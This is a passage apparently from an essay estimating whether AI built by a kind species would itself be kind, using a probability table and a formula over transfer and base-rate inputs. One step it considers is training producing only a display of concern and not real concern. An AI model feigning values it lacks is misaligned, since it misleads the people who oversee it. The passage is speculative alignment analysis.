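| 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three. They show that when transfer is unlikely, the chance that a species is kind has little effect on the chance that its AI is kind. Under a uniform prior, the human example raises *s* from 50% to 67%. With *t* at 10% and *o* at 1%, that raises the chance of a kind AI only from 6% to 7.6%.

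The last row shows a difficulty with Zhang's even odds that came up earlier. Each of the three inputs is a probability for a yes-or-no question, so someone who knew nothing might set each at 50%. The formula then gives 62.5% for the machine question, which is also a yes-or-no question and should have started at 50% by the same rule.

We could estimate *t* by dividing the process into steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training produces real concern and not just a display of it, a 50% chance that the concern survives later training, and a 40% chance that it survives competition and reflection. The product is 10%. The experiments on language models bear mostly on the first two steps, and only for present methods. As with the accidents in human history, adding steps lowers the product only if each one is a separate way for kindness to fail.

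For the AI that humans build, *s* is about humans rather than a random species. If Christiano is right that humans are kind, *s* is 100% and the formula becomes *t* + (1 − *t*)*o*. Anyone who puts the chance of a kind AI below 0.1% must then put both *t* and *o* below 0.1%. Facts about aliens would affect this estimate only indirectly. For example, if kindness turned out to be common among species with very different histories, that would suggest it needs few special conditions, and we could reasonably raise *o*.
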